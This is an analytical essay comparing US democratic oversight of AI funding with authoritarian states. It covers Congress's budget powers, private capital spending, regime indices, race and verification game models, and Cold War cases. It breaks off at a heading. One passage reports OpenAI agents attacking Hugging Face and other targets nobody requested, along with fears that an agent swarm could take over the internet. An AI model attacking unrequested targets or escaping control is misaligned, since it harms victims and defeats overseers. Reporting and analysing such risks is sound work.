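# Democratic oversight of AI funding and development in the United States, compared with authoritarian states

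## Who pays for AI in the United States, and who can say no

Democratic oversight of artificial intelligence is how elected bodies, courts, auditors and voters learn what governments and companies do with AI and decide whether to fund, permit or refuse it. In the United States, this falls to Congress, the president and executive agencies, fifty state governments and thousands of local ones. Private companies pay for most frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of training them, which makes it the hardest kind of AI to oversee.

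Oversight matters most where it can produce restraint, which means slowing, stopping or setting binding conditions on the funding, development or use of a technology. Governments and companies often resist restraint by pointing to a technology race, in which each rival speeds up because it fears another will get the technology first. Whether a democracy is better or worse placed than an authoritarian state to hold back in such a race depends first on who pays for the technology and who has the authority to refuse.

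### How federal money moves

The US Constitution gives Congress the power of the purse. The government may spend only money that Congress has appropriated by law ("No Money shall be drawn from the Treasury ...").

The yearly budget cycle starts when the president sends Congress a request for the coming fiscal year, which runs from October to September. The agencies then send more detail. For fiscal 2027, the White House sent its totals on April 3, 2026, and the Pentagon sent its line-by-line figures on April 21, according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. A request has no legal force, and a headline figure for federal AI money may be only a requested amount.

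Congress then passes two kinds of bill. An authorization bill permits a programme and sets its rules, and an appropriation bill provides the money. Different committees write them and may propose different amounts. For a group of major weapons in the 2027 request, the House Armed Services Committee proposed to authorize $1.7 billion more than the Pentagon had asked for, while the House Appropriations Committee proposed to provide $3.2 billion less. Both chambers must pass each bill, so each chamber is a veto point, an institution that can stop a decision by refusing it. The Senate minority can usually block a bill too, because most bills need sixty of a hundred votes to end debate.

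When Congress misses the October deadline, it normally passes a continuing resolution, which temporarily funds agencies at roughly the previous year's level. In late November 2026, the Department of Energy was operating under one that was due to expire on December 11.

Reconciliation is a budget procedure that lets certain spending and tax bills, separate from the annual appropriation bills, pass the Senate by simple majority instead of needing sixty votes. The budget committees instruct other committees to write parts of the bill. For defence, those are the armed services committees, not the appropriators who normally review the accounts line by line. Bills passed this way can lack much of the usual detail. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2025 reconciliation law funded defence for broad purposes and particular weapons without the usual explanatory document tying each provision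 to a budget account. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said one reason for requesting funds this way was flexibility over when to commit the money.

After Congress approves funding, the executive branch has to spend the money, and in 2026 that step was in dispute. Withholding funds that Congress has provided is called impoundment, and a 1974 law restricts it. In *Gil on the Hill February 2026*, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) described a fight over impoundment just after Congress had settled most science budgets for the year, and advised anyone with an interest in federal money to watch what the administration actually paid out. Congress can therefore refuse funding more easily than it can make a reluctant president spend, which may take a lawsuit.

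### How Congress learns what happened to the money

The most visible means of oversight is the hearing, where a committee questions officials in public. How much the committee learns depends on what the witness knows and will admit. When members of the House science committee asked the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about nearly $1 billion in delayed National Science Foundation grants, he replied that he was not aware of the details (Scientific American, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

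If a witness doesn't volunteer enough information, a congressional committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. The majority party generally controls that power, so an election can change who faces questions even if the law stays the same.

Reporting requirements are duller but probably catch more. Congress writes them into spending laws or the explanatory statements that accompany them. *Congress Enacts AI Provisions in Five-Bill Spending Package* (Pagano, Rickhoff and colleagues, 2026) lists those in the package that the House passed 217 to 214 on February 3, 2026. The Treasury has 270 days to report how much it uses AI in sanctions, anti-money-laundering and intelligence programmes. The Small Business Administration has 180 days to list every AI, software and cybersecurity project of the previous year. The Pentagon must report quarterly on joint technology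 work, including AI, with Australia and Britain. These requirements cover the government's own AI use and projects, and none requires companies to disclose what they are training.

Two kinds of auditor check what agencies report about themselves. The Government Accountability Office, led by the Comptroller General, audits and investigates for Congress. Inspectors general work inside the agencies, investigate waste and misconduct, and report to both Congress and the agency's head. Congress also used to have an Office of Technology Assessment to study technology itself, but the office closed after Congress withdrew its funding in 1995. The Government Accountability Office has taken over part of that work. For instance, the February 2026 law orders the Comptroller General to complete a technology assessment of wearable medical devices, and the use of AI in them, within eighteen months.

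All these channels depend on people being free to answer, and in November 2026 the White House moved to narrow them. Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress and would take control in January. On November 20 President Trump signed an order requiring federal contractors and subcontractors to consult the administration about congressional inquiries and to withhold whatever the administration considers privileged (*Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Agencies must consider cancelling the contracts of companies that do not comply, or barring them from new ones, according to *Trump orders contractors to notify White House before responding to Congress* (Inquisitr, 2026), which gives the order's number as 14438. Earlier that week the White House counsel, Will Scharf, had told agencies to get approval before agreeing to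 appear before Congress. He also dismissed requests from the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee to preserve documents, saying that Democrats were not yet the majority and could not compel anyone.

The order covers tens of thousands of businesses, including any AI developer with a federal contract. It is uncertain how much information the order will hide. Presidents of both parties have claimed executive privilege, which protects the confidentiality of White House deliberations, but the privilege has limits that the courts may have to define. Even a weak claim can delay an answer for months, which is a long time in AI.

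### Private money beside public money

Private AI funding is usually measured by capital expenditure, which is company spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the combined 2026 plans of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's owner), Microsoft and Meta at $720–740 billion, and EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same range. The Turkish-language *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* reports that $496.7 billion was spent from January to September 2026, up from $257.4 billion in the same months of 2025. Fitzgerald counts over $515 billion for the same nine months of 2026, probably because the two sources treat leased equipment differently.

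No comparable single figure exists for federal funding, because Congress spreads AI money across many accounts. The Federation of American Scientists tracked the 2024 appropriation bills and found 65 AI provisions in the Senate's versions and 44 in the House's, many worth a few million dollars or carrying no money. The federal rows below are therefore examples and cannot be added up. The enacted sums come from Pagano and colleagues, the defence request from the Congressional Research Service, and the figures for the Genesis Mission, the government's AI-for-science programme, from FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

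| Payer and purpose | Spent or enacted | Planned or requested | Standing in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $175.7 billion, January–September 2026 | $220 billion for 2026 | Company decision |
| Alphabet | $132 billion, same period | $195–205 billion | Company decision |
| Microsoft | About $106 billion, same period | $170 billion | Company decision |
| Meta | $83.1 billion, same period | $135–145 billion | Company decision |
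| Civilian research: data science and AI at the National Institutes of Health | $135 million | – | Enacted for fiscal 2026 |
| Genesis Mission, about 15 agencies | – | More than $5 billion | Agency commitments, not a separate appropriation |
| Genesis Mission: Energy Department's AI and quantum office | – | $1.2 billion | Requested for fiscal 2027; both chambers rejected it |
| Genesis Mission: work in three Energy Department offices | – | Up to about $467.8 million | Senate committee draft for fiscal 2027 |
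| Defence: joint technology work with Australia and Britain, AI included | $40 million extra | – | Enacted for fiscal 2026 |
| Defence: administration priorities, AI included | – | Part of $350 billion | Requested for fiscal 2027 through reconciliation; not enacted |

The four companies spent $207 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. That is about $2.25 billion a day. At that rate, the Senate committee's entire ceiling for Genesis work would cover about five hours of the companies' spending, and the agencies' $5 billion would cover a little over two days.

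The comparison is imprecise on both sides. Capital expenditure overstates private spending on frontier AI because it includes Amazon's warehouses, and much data centre capacity runs ordinary cloud services. The public figures omit classified programmes, and the defence request could add a large sum if Congress granted it. Congress looks unlikely to do so through reconciliation, the route the Pentagon proposed. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, said in November that Congress was out of time for reconciliation, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House*. Even with generous corrections, enacted public funding is tiny compared with private spending.

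The Genesis Mission shows that a congressional refusal has limited effect even within the federal budget. The White House announced the programme in November 2025, under the Department of Energy, to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). It had no defined budget. Kratsios later pledged $5 billion in testimony, saying the money would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies. In the same testimony, he said he expected overall federal science funding to fall in 2027. By October 2026 the programme had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). That month's announcement included $159 million in new awards (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*).

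Companies have added $2.5 billion to Genesis in computing time, access to models and similar contributions. So when both chambers rejected the $1.2 billion request, they blocked one budget line but the programme continued. Its director, Darío Gil, disputes reports that his office is diverting other research money to it. He also told FedScoop that Genesis cannot reach its intended scale without Congress. He is probably right, so Congress can limit the size of such a programme more easily than it can end it.

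### The indirect means

Congress directly controls the funding for only a small part of frontier AI. Amazon's directors and, behind them, its shareholders and lenders can refuse the company's building plans outright, but no congressional committee votes on those plans.

Investors objected in the autumn of 2026, but the big technology companies barely changed their spending plans. The companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after their third-quarter results, Finance.ua reports, and Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together had spent $45.2 billion more in the quarter than their businesses brought in. Meta still raised the bottom of its planned spending range by $5 billion, while Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion because of late deliveries. But companies that have used up their own cash must raise it elsewhere, and Alphabet has announced plans to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta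 $95 billion. That gives lenders, and anyone who regulates lending, more influence than they had when the companies paid out of profits.

Government has six main indirect means of its own:

- Tax law. Congress decides how quickly a company may deduct the cost of chips and buildings from its taxable profit, which changes what a data centre really costs.
- Credit. A July 2025 executive order told the secretary of commerce to start an initiative of financial support for data centres. The AI Now Institute, in *Reassert Congressional Authority over White House AI Executive Order Overreach*, argues that Congress can make such support pass through appropriations and attach conditions to loans, guarantees, grants and advance purchase agreements.
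- Procurement. Agencies buy AI services and can write terms into the contract. The November order on contractors works this way, although its purpose is to limit what Congress hears.
- Export licences. An export licence is government permission to sell a controlled product, such as an advanced AI chip, to a foreign buyer.
- Land and electricity permits. Counties, cities and state utility regulators decide whether a data centre may go up and on what terms it gets power.
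- Safety law. Congress or a state can require developers to test models, report incidents or meet other conditions, unless preemption, federal law displacing state law on the same matter, removes the state's power.

The AI Now Institute campaigns for tighter control of the industry, but its constitutional point is sound for anything that requires federal spending. It applies less to the rest of the list, because a faster permit or an easier export rule costs the government almost nothing, and the president can often grant it without asking Congress for money. Control over most of the indirect means is also divided among different authorities. A county can refuse to allow a data center but has no authority over the model inside it, and the Commerce Department can block a sale abroad without stopping training at home.

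### Which states are authoritarian

An authoritarian state is one where citizens cannot remove their rulers in free elections and the legislature does not independently check those rulers. Two widely used indices help identify such states. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg asks scholars and country experts to score hundreds of features of a political system, typically with five or more experts scoring each feature. Freedom House, an American nonprofit, rates political rights and civil liberties on a 100-point scale.

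V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classifies the United States in 2025 as an electoral democracy, a country with free and fair elections but weaker checks on the executive than a liberal democracy has. It classifies Russia as an electoral autocracy, which holds elections that are not free and fair, and China and Saudi Arabia as closed autocracies, which have no multiparty elections for their national rulers. Russia, China and Saudi Arabia are all in the lowest tenth of countries on V-Dem's liberal democracy index, and the United Arab Emirates is in the second-lowest tenth.

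Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) gives the United States 81 points, Russia 12 and China 9. Durden's *Finland Flourishes As Freedom Flounders In The 'Land Of The Free'* (2026) gives the Emirates 18. That figure is second-hand, from the blog ZeroHedge, but it fits V-Dem's placing of the country.

The indices agree on which countries are democracies and which are autocracies, but disagree about how far the United States has moved towards autocracy. Freedom House lowered the US score by three points for 2025. V-Dem lowered its liberal democracy score for the country from 0.75 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, the largest one-year fall in its American data since 1789, and ranks it 51st of 179. These scores are uncertain expert judgements, and V-Dem gives a range of 0.51 to 0.62 for the new one. Nord and colleagues find that legislative constraints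 on the executive, the component most relevant to AI funding, fell furthest, losing a third of their value in a single year, while the electoral components stayed stable. American voters could still replace their rulers in 2026, and did replace the majority in Congress, but between elections the legislature was checking the president less than at any time in over a century.

### Five questions

Five questions are more useful than a label such as "democracy" for working out who can stop a particular project. They apply equally to a Cold War weapons programme, a county vote on a data centre and a Gulf investment fund.

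1. Who pays? Whoever supplies the money can usually attach conditions to it.
2. Who can refuse? The answer has to name veto points that work in practice as well as on paper.
3. Who is informed? A body that learns of a project only after the contracts are signed has little left to refuse.
4. What stopped? A hearing or a critical report may change nothing, so the test is a programme, purchase or building that ended, shrank or took on binding conditions.
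5. What continued elsewhere? Work that one legislature or regulator halts can move to another budget, company or country.

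## Does the form of government decide who can restrain a race?

The five questions apply to any state, so they leave open whether democracies or authoritarian states are better at restraint. Four answers compete:

- Democracies restrain better, because voters bear the cost of a race and legislatures can refuse to fund it.
- Authoritarian states restrain better, because a ruler can simply order a halt.
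- Democracies cannot afford restraint, because authoritarian rivals will not reciprocate.
- The race matters more than the form of government, because mutual fear pushes both kinds of state in the same direction.

Few people hold any of these answers in a pure form. Most of the mechanisms behind them come from political scientists who studied wars, debts and weapons treaties, and some of those mechanisms support more than one answer.

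### Why democracies might hold back

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that citizens who must fight and pay for a war will hesitate to agree to one. A technology race also costs money, so a government that answers to taxpayers might enter fewer races and leave them sooner.

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, turns this intuition into a model called selectorate theory. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in office. A leader can spend revenue on private rewards, which go only to the coalition, or on public goods such as roads and security, which benefit everyone. A ruler with $1 billion to spend and a coalition of 1,000 generals and officials can give each of them $1 million, which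 buys a lot of loyalty. The same money split among a coalition of 50 million voters would be only $20 each, so the ruler does better to spend it on something the whole country can use. Failed policies are therefore more likely to remove an elected leader than a ruler with a small coalition, who can survive them as long as the coalition keeps getting its rewards.

This gives an elected leader good reason to drop an expensive project that delivers nothing. But security is a public good, and Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also argue that elected leaders try harder to win the wars they enter because they are more likely to lose office if defeated. If voters come to see second place in AI as a defeat, the theory predicts that a democracy will race harder.

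In *Veto Players* (2002), George Tsebelis studied the institutions that hold a veto rather than the voters. The more such institutions there are, and the further apart their preferences, the fewer changes all of them will accept. For example, suppose a programme costs $100 million a year, and the House wants to spend $60 million, the Senate $90 million and the president $120 million. Both chambers would accept a cut to $90 million, but the president would refuse it. Both chambers would refuse an increase, so spending would stay at $100 million even though none of them wanted that amount.

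Vetoes block new laws, so their effect depends on what happens without one. A federal programme that depends on annual appropriations loses its funding unless a new law passes, so a veto can stop it. But company spending on AI continues unless a new law gets past every veto point, which is a serious problem for the view that democracies are better at restraining a race.

Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. Veto points protect a safety law once it has passed, since repealing it takes as much agreement as enacting it did. But they also make the first such law hard to pass, and companies can build a great deal in the meantime.

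A democracy may also find it easier to make a believable promise. James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) introduced the concept of audience costs, the standing a leader loses at home by making a public threat and then backing down. That loss is more dangerous for a leader whom voters can remove, so foreign governments have more reason to believe the threat. The same logic can apply to a promise of restraint. If a president announced a limit and then broke it, journalists or the opposition could expose the breach and voters could punish it. A rival government that expects this can trust the promise a little more.

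Every step can fail, since voters may not notice the breach or may approve of it. Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that elites in many authoritarian states can punish a leader who backs down, so the democratic advantage is smaller than it appears. Leaders can also commit to racing just as publicly. President Trump opposed calls for a slowdown in September 2026 by saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026), so slowing down would now hurt him politically.

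Cheap credit helps democracies sustain a race rather than restrain one. In *The Democratic Advantage* (2003), Kenneth Schultz and Barry Weingast argue that it helps explain why Britain outlasted richer and more populous France, and why the United States outlasted the Soviet Union. In their account, representative institutions let lenders and their allies punish a government that defaults, so lenders trust the government to repay and charge it less interest. On $100 billion of debt, annual interest is $3 billion at 3% and $7 billion at 7%. Over decades, the state with the lower rate can sustain a rivalry that the other can no longer afford. In AI, though, companies do most of the borrowing, so this advantage would matter much more if the US government took over a large share of the cost.

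### What the spending records show

Benjamin Fordham and Thomas Walker tested Kant's claim in *Kantian Liberalism, Regime Type, and Military Resource Allocation* (2005) by comparing the share of national resources that states devoted to their militaries from 1816 to 1997. They controlled for other pressures on military budgets, such as war, and found that democracies generally devoted a smaller share.

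Later studies reach similar conclusions but find large differences among democracies. *Military Expenditures and Political Regimes* (2015), by Ünal Töngür, Sara Hsu and Adem Yavuz Elveren, covers more than 130 countries from 1963 to 2000 and finds that social democracies tended to spend less on their militaries. *Institutional Determinants of Military Spending* (2012), by Daniel Albalate, Germà Bel and Ferran Elias, uses data on 157 countries from 1988 to 2006 and finds that presidential democracies, which include the United States, spent more on defence than parliamentary ones.

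These results support Kant, but they are weak evidence about a race in a single technology. A rich democracy can spend a small share of its income and still outspend everyone else. Peaceful neighbours may make it easier for a country both to become a democracy and to keep its army small, in which case democracy is not the cause of the small army. Authoritarian governments also publish less reliable budgets. For AI, the biggest gap in the data is that military budgets leave out American technology companies' own spending, which amounts to hundreds of billions of dollars.

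### Why a ruler's order might work better

The case for authoritarian restraint starts from how slowly other governments act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He noted that in four years AI had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If he is even roughly right, a law that takes two years to pass will arrive late.

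An authoritarian ruler can act faster for the reasons that Tsebelis and the selectorate theorists give. Few bodies can refuse the order, and the ruler needs to satisfy only a small coalition, which he or she can compensate if a halt costs it money. Companies cannot count on winning in court or waiting for the next election. China used this power in its crackdown on its technology companies, which began in 2020.

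Hardly anyone argues outright that the form of government decides who can restrain a race, and the most useful statement of this position is posed as a question. In *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, Hanania observes that the Chinese state is more than willing to use force against things it considers harmful and routinely censors video games to protect public morals, and asks why it is not already trying to slow AI research.

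An authoritarian ruler who can halt AI development may have no reason to. One who sees AI as a source of wealth, surveillance and military strength will use the same authority to speed it up. Authoritarian rulers also have a harder time learning that something has gone wrong, because officials risk their careers by reporting bad news and newspapers cannot easily report it. Even if a ruler does order a halt, he or she can cancel it without anyone else's agreement.

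Authoritarian states probably have more power than democracies to slow AI development, but there is much less assurance that they will use it. Beijing may not have concluded that the danger justifies a slowdown, and it might be able to act quickly if it did. China's state-backed press does acknowledge the danger. In September 2026 the Global Times warned that excluding China from AI innovation would raise the "risks of loss of control" worldwide, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. But the newspaper was arguing against American restrictions and did not propose a Chinese slowdown.

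### The rival who keeps going

A democracy that can restrain itself might still be foolish to do so alone. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything, would give its owner "a decisive military advantage", so the United States had to build it before China did. He wanted a large lead partly for safety, because a country two years ahead could spend six months checking a dangerous system, while one only two months ahead would be tempted to skip the check.

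Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) is more cautious. Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes a contest over data, computing power, talent and institutions. He wants democracies to work together so that authoritarian governments do not set the terms for how the world uses AI. But he also warns that competition can tempt militaries to field systems before they are safe, so he partly agrees with those who blame the race itself.

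Amodei's position has changed more than the others'. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes that phrase as typical of the case for racing. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, dealt mainly with AI's dangers. Zvi's critical review, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, still read it as a commitment to racing, because Amodei ruled out most measures that required sacrifice on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless. Amodei's company, Anthropic, takes a similar view of the rivalry in a paper on two possible outcomes for 2028, arguing that democracies must lead in AI and should not waste their advantage in computing power.

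By September, Amodei wanted the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. Progress had become much faster since about the summer because AI had begun to help build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei fears that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now believes an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

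He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Each leading company would give outside evaluators employee-level access, which Anthropic committed to do without waiting for the others. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. Democracies would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make models safe and evaluators time to confirm it, while training continues.

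Amodei thinks democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their companies lead Chinese projects. Bauschard (2026) quotes his reasoning in *The Race to What?*. Projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would run the safety risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and even if nothing went wrong, those projects would be able "to militarily dominate democracies". Amodei therefore wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, less smuggling and better protection against the theft of models. Kumari reports that he expects such measures to widen the American lead over the next three to five years.

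This plan has a timing problem. A country that slows down uses up its lead, and it can do so only once. Kumari, citing Fortune, puts American companies "months ahead" in performance, but Amodei hopes for one or two extra years. The present lead is therefore probably too short to cover the whole slowdown, and the measures that would enlarge it may take longer to work than the six to twelve months in his warning. Unless China slows down too, the pause has to be shorter than the one he thinks would help.

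The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026), a conservative commentary, objects that even this much restraint is risky, because the United States would have to hold back before it knew whether China would, and China could still obtain smuggled chips, rent computing power abroad or steal the models. The article contrasts Amodei with Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who had claimed a month earlier that delaying American releases by even a month could add significant risk to American leadership. Amodei's proposal addresses the objection by having a country give up only part of its lead, so that it is still ahead when the pause ends, but this requires someone to measure the lead accurately.

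Bauschard doubts that anyone can. Different countries may lead in the best model, cyber defence, robots or the number of factories that use AI. He also asks why Amodei worries about AI escaping control in America but assumes that it would stay under control in China. This objection is weaker, since the passage he quotes covers both possibilities. His better objection is that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were about to gain a lasting advantage, they might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American projects before it was too late. In that case, a large lead would make the United States less safe for a while. Bauschard still agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he objects that people use "lead" as a reason to accelerate without saying what it means.

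Amodei's language may also make China less likely to reciprocate. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate after Amodei has called it a "grave danger", and suggests starting instead from what both sides stand to lose. NDTV reports that the Global Times had already described Amodei's essay as a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back. Karpf adds a commercial reason for suspicion, which is that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed a slower race. A Chinese official could cite all of this as a reason to refuse to cooperate, even if Amodei is right about China.

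### Secret cheating and the trouble with inspection

Amodei accepts an agreement with China if each side can verify that the other is complying, or if the agreement is narrow enough that a breach would not be disastrous. Kumari lists the options Amodei considers, which range from a ban on particular dangerous uses, through tests for acute risks and a global standards body, to limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Amodei thinks a limit on the overall pace of development would be much harder, because the temptation to break it could be enormous.

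*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that arms control agreements are rare because inspections must reveal enough to prove that a state is complying without exposing its defences. Inspectors who enter a military site to confirm that a banned missile is absent may also learn which other missiles are there and how to destroy them. A state's rival won't trust an agreement that allows too few inspectors, but the state may prefer an arms race to the exposure that too many would bring.

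According to Katzke and Futerman, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later identified two features of a technology that make this conflict worse. The first is that its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, so inspections must be more intrusive. The second is that it is used widely across the army and economy, so inspectors see more secrets along the way. General-purpose AI has both features. Katzke and Futerman conclude that arms control for AI as a whole is unlikely to succeed, but that a treaty limited to superintelligence has better prospects, because building it would need very large data centres that satellites can see. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power. That caveat is important because, according to Kumari, Chinese companies already get more out of limited computing resources.

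The form of government affects inspection because some societies are easier to see into than others. The following example is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Two states have signed an agreement to limit AI. A state that cheats in secret gains *g* if nobody notices and loses *c* if its rival detects it, which happens with probability *p*. Cheating pays on average when

(1 − *p*)*g* > *pc*

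Let *g* and *c* both equal 10. The open state has a free press, legislative committees and employees who can talk to reporters, so its *p* is 0.8. The closed state has none of these, so its *p* is 0.3.

| State | Chance of detection | Expected gain, (1 − *p*)*g* | Expected loss, *pc* | Net result of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.8 | 2 | 8 | −6 |
| Closed | 0.3 | 7 | 3 | +4 |

Only the closed state cheats, even though both states want the same things and face the same penalty. The closed state also has trouble proving its innocence when it complies. Its rival knows that it could cheat safely, and so may decide not to sign. The best-known historical case of such cheating is the secret biological weapons programme that the Soviet Union ran in breach of a treaty it had signed.

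A treaty can deter the closed state from cheating by raising the penalty, reducing the gain or making detection more likely. With *g* at 10, the penalty would have to exceed about 23. If the penalty stays at 10, the gain has to fall below about 4.3, which is the reasoning behind Amodei's narrow agreements. Inspection can instead raise *p*, which only has to pass 0.5 when the gain and loss are equal. The open state would also have an incentive to cheat if the gain rose above 40, even with an 80% chance of detection. Those who expect superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage think the gain is very large.

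The example gives each form of government a fixed chance of detection, although satellites can watch a closed country and democracies can hide classified programmes from most of their own legislators. It assumes that cheating is detected in time to punish it, which may be false if the cheater already has a decisive weapon. It also assumes that the state is the cheater, but a company might break the rules without telling its government.

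The largest omission is open racing. A state that refuses to sign an agreement, or publicly withdraws from one, has nothing to hide, so the chance of detection doesn't matter. In 2026 the United States is racing openly, and companies disclose their spending plans in quarterly reports. Openness can make a state more trustworthy within an agreement without necessarily making it more willing to join one.

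### When the race matters more than the regime

Katzke and Futerman agree with those who want to race that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. But they argue that these assumptions make the race itself extremely dangerous. A rival that expects permanent military inferiority has reason to attack the project before it is finished. A system that can defeat any army is catastrophic if its makers lose control of it. Even if they keep control, the few people who command it could overpower their own country's institutions.

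The third danger is that a democracy could lose its checks and balances even if it wins the race. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence would have to be fast and secret, so legislators and the public would have little chance to shape the result.

They model the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. They give each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table fits this description only if the first number in each cell belongs to the player who chooses the column.) Racing alone is worth less than shared restraint because the winner still faces war, loss of control and political upheaval.

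If one state puts the chance that the other will hold back at *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is better once *q* exceeds one ninth, or about 11%, so with these payoffs even poor verification would be enough to establish the trust required.

But the result depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If that value rises from 2 to 9, holding back makes sense for a state only if it is more than 50% confident that its rival will too. Above 10, the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Amodei's remark about the enormous incentive to break a broad agreement suggests that he considers the real situation closer to this, so the two camps disagree mainly about how bad it would be to win.

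Low trust can produce a race even when everyone sees the danger. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% risk of disaster if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States refrains, which it considers just as bad as the disaster. A government that cares only about survival will then build superintelligence, whether or not that government is elected.

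Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, examines how the fear of a rival changes domestic law. He calls the result the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. It rests on three assumptions, and he rejects all of them:

- Deregulation produces a lasting lead. Abiri answers that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two in thirteen months.
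- Regulation slows innovation severely. He answers that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment.
- Winning without safeguards makes a country safer. He answers that weaker oversight gives adversaries better tools for disinformation, spreads the means to make biological weapons and makes uncontrollable AI more likely.

Abiri's case against the first assumption is good but not conclusive, because test scores can converge while one country stays ahead on the hardest work. Kumari reports that American models still have an advantage on the most complex tasks. As Abiri notes, the evidence on regulation and innovation comes largely from environmental rules, and an AI company that has to delay a model may not respond like a car maker that has to redesign an engine. His third answer is the hardest to dismiss, since a stolen or copied model is dangerous no matter who built it first.

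Governments also helped create the rivalry they now cite. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, people worried in 2021 and 2022 about misuse of advanced AI in general. The worry then narrowed to China as an "authoritarian" actor that might reach human-level AI first, and in October 2022 Washington combined promotion of its own companies with sweeping export controls. Because the race depends partly on how governments describe each other, it may be easier to slow than if technology made it inevitable.

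Katzke and Futerman's argument about the race is weakest where it assumes that leaders understand both the rewards of winning and the risks. NDTV reports that President Trump spoke of winning while saying that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the risks. A leader who believes in the rewards but not the risks will see a prisoner's dilemma and race, even if inspection improves.

Beliefs can change, however, and here the form of government matters again, because people in a democracy can publicly disagree with the leader and campaign to replace him. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, takes up that call and recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The two governments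 would work out how each could check the other if they agreed to slow down, but neither would have to agree to that yet.

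## Three Cold War races and how each side decided

Around 1970 the United States and the Soviet Union each had to decide how far to go with supersonic airliners, defences against nuclear missiles, and biological weapons. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev were in power for the main decisions, so the three cases compare the same rivals across different technologies. Congress ended the American airliner against Nixon's wishes. It let him start building a missile defence but later shut it down. Nixon gave up biological weapons without needing a vote in Congress.

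The United States held back in all three races, so these cases make it look more restrained than it was. In the same years it began putting several warheads on each of its long-range missiles, and the Soviet Union followed. The three races can therefore illustrate how a democracy restrains itself, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does so.

### Where new weapons came from

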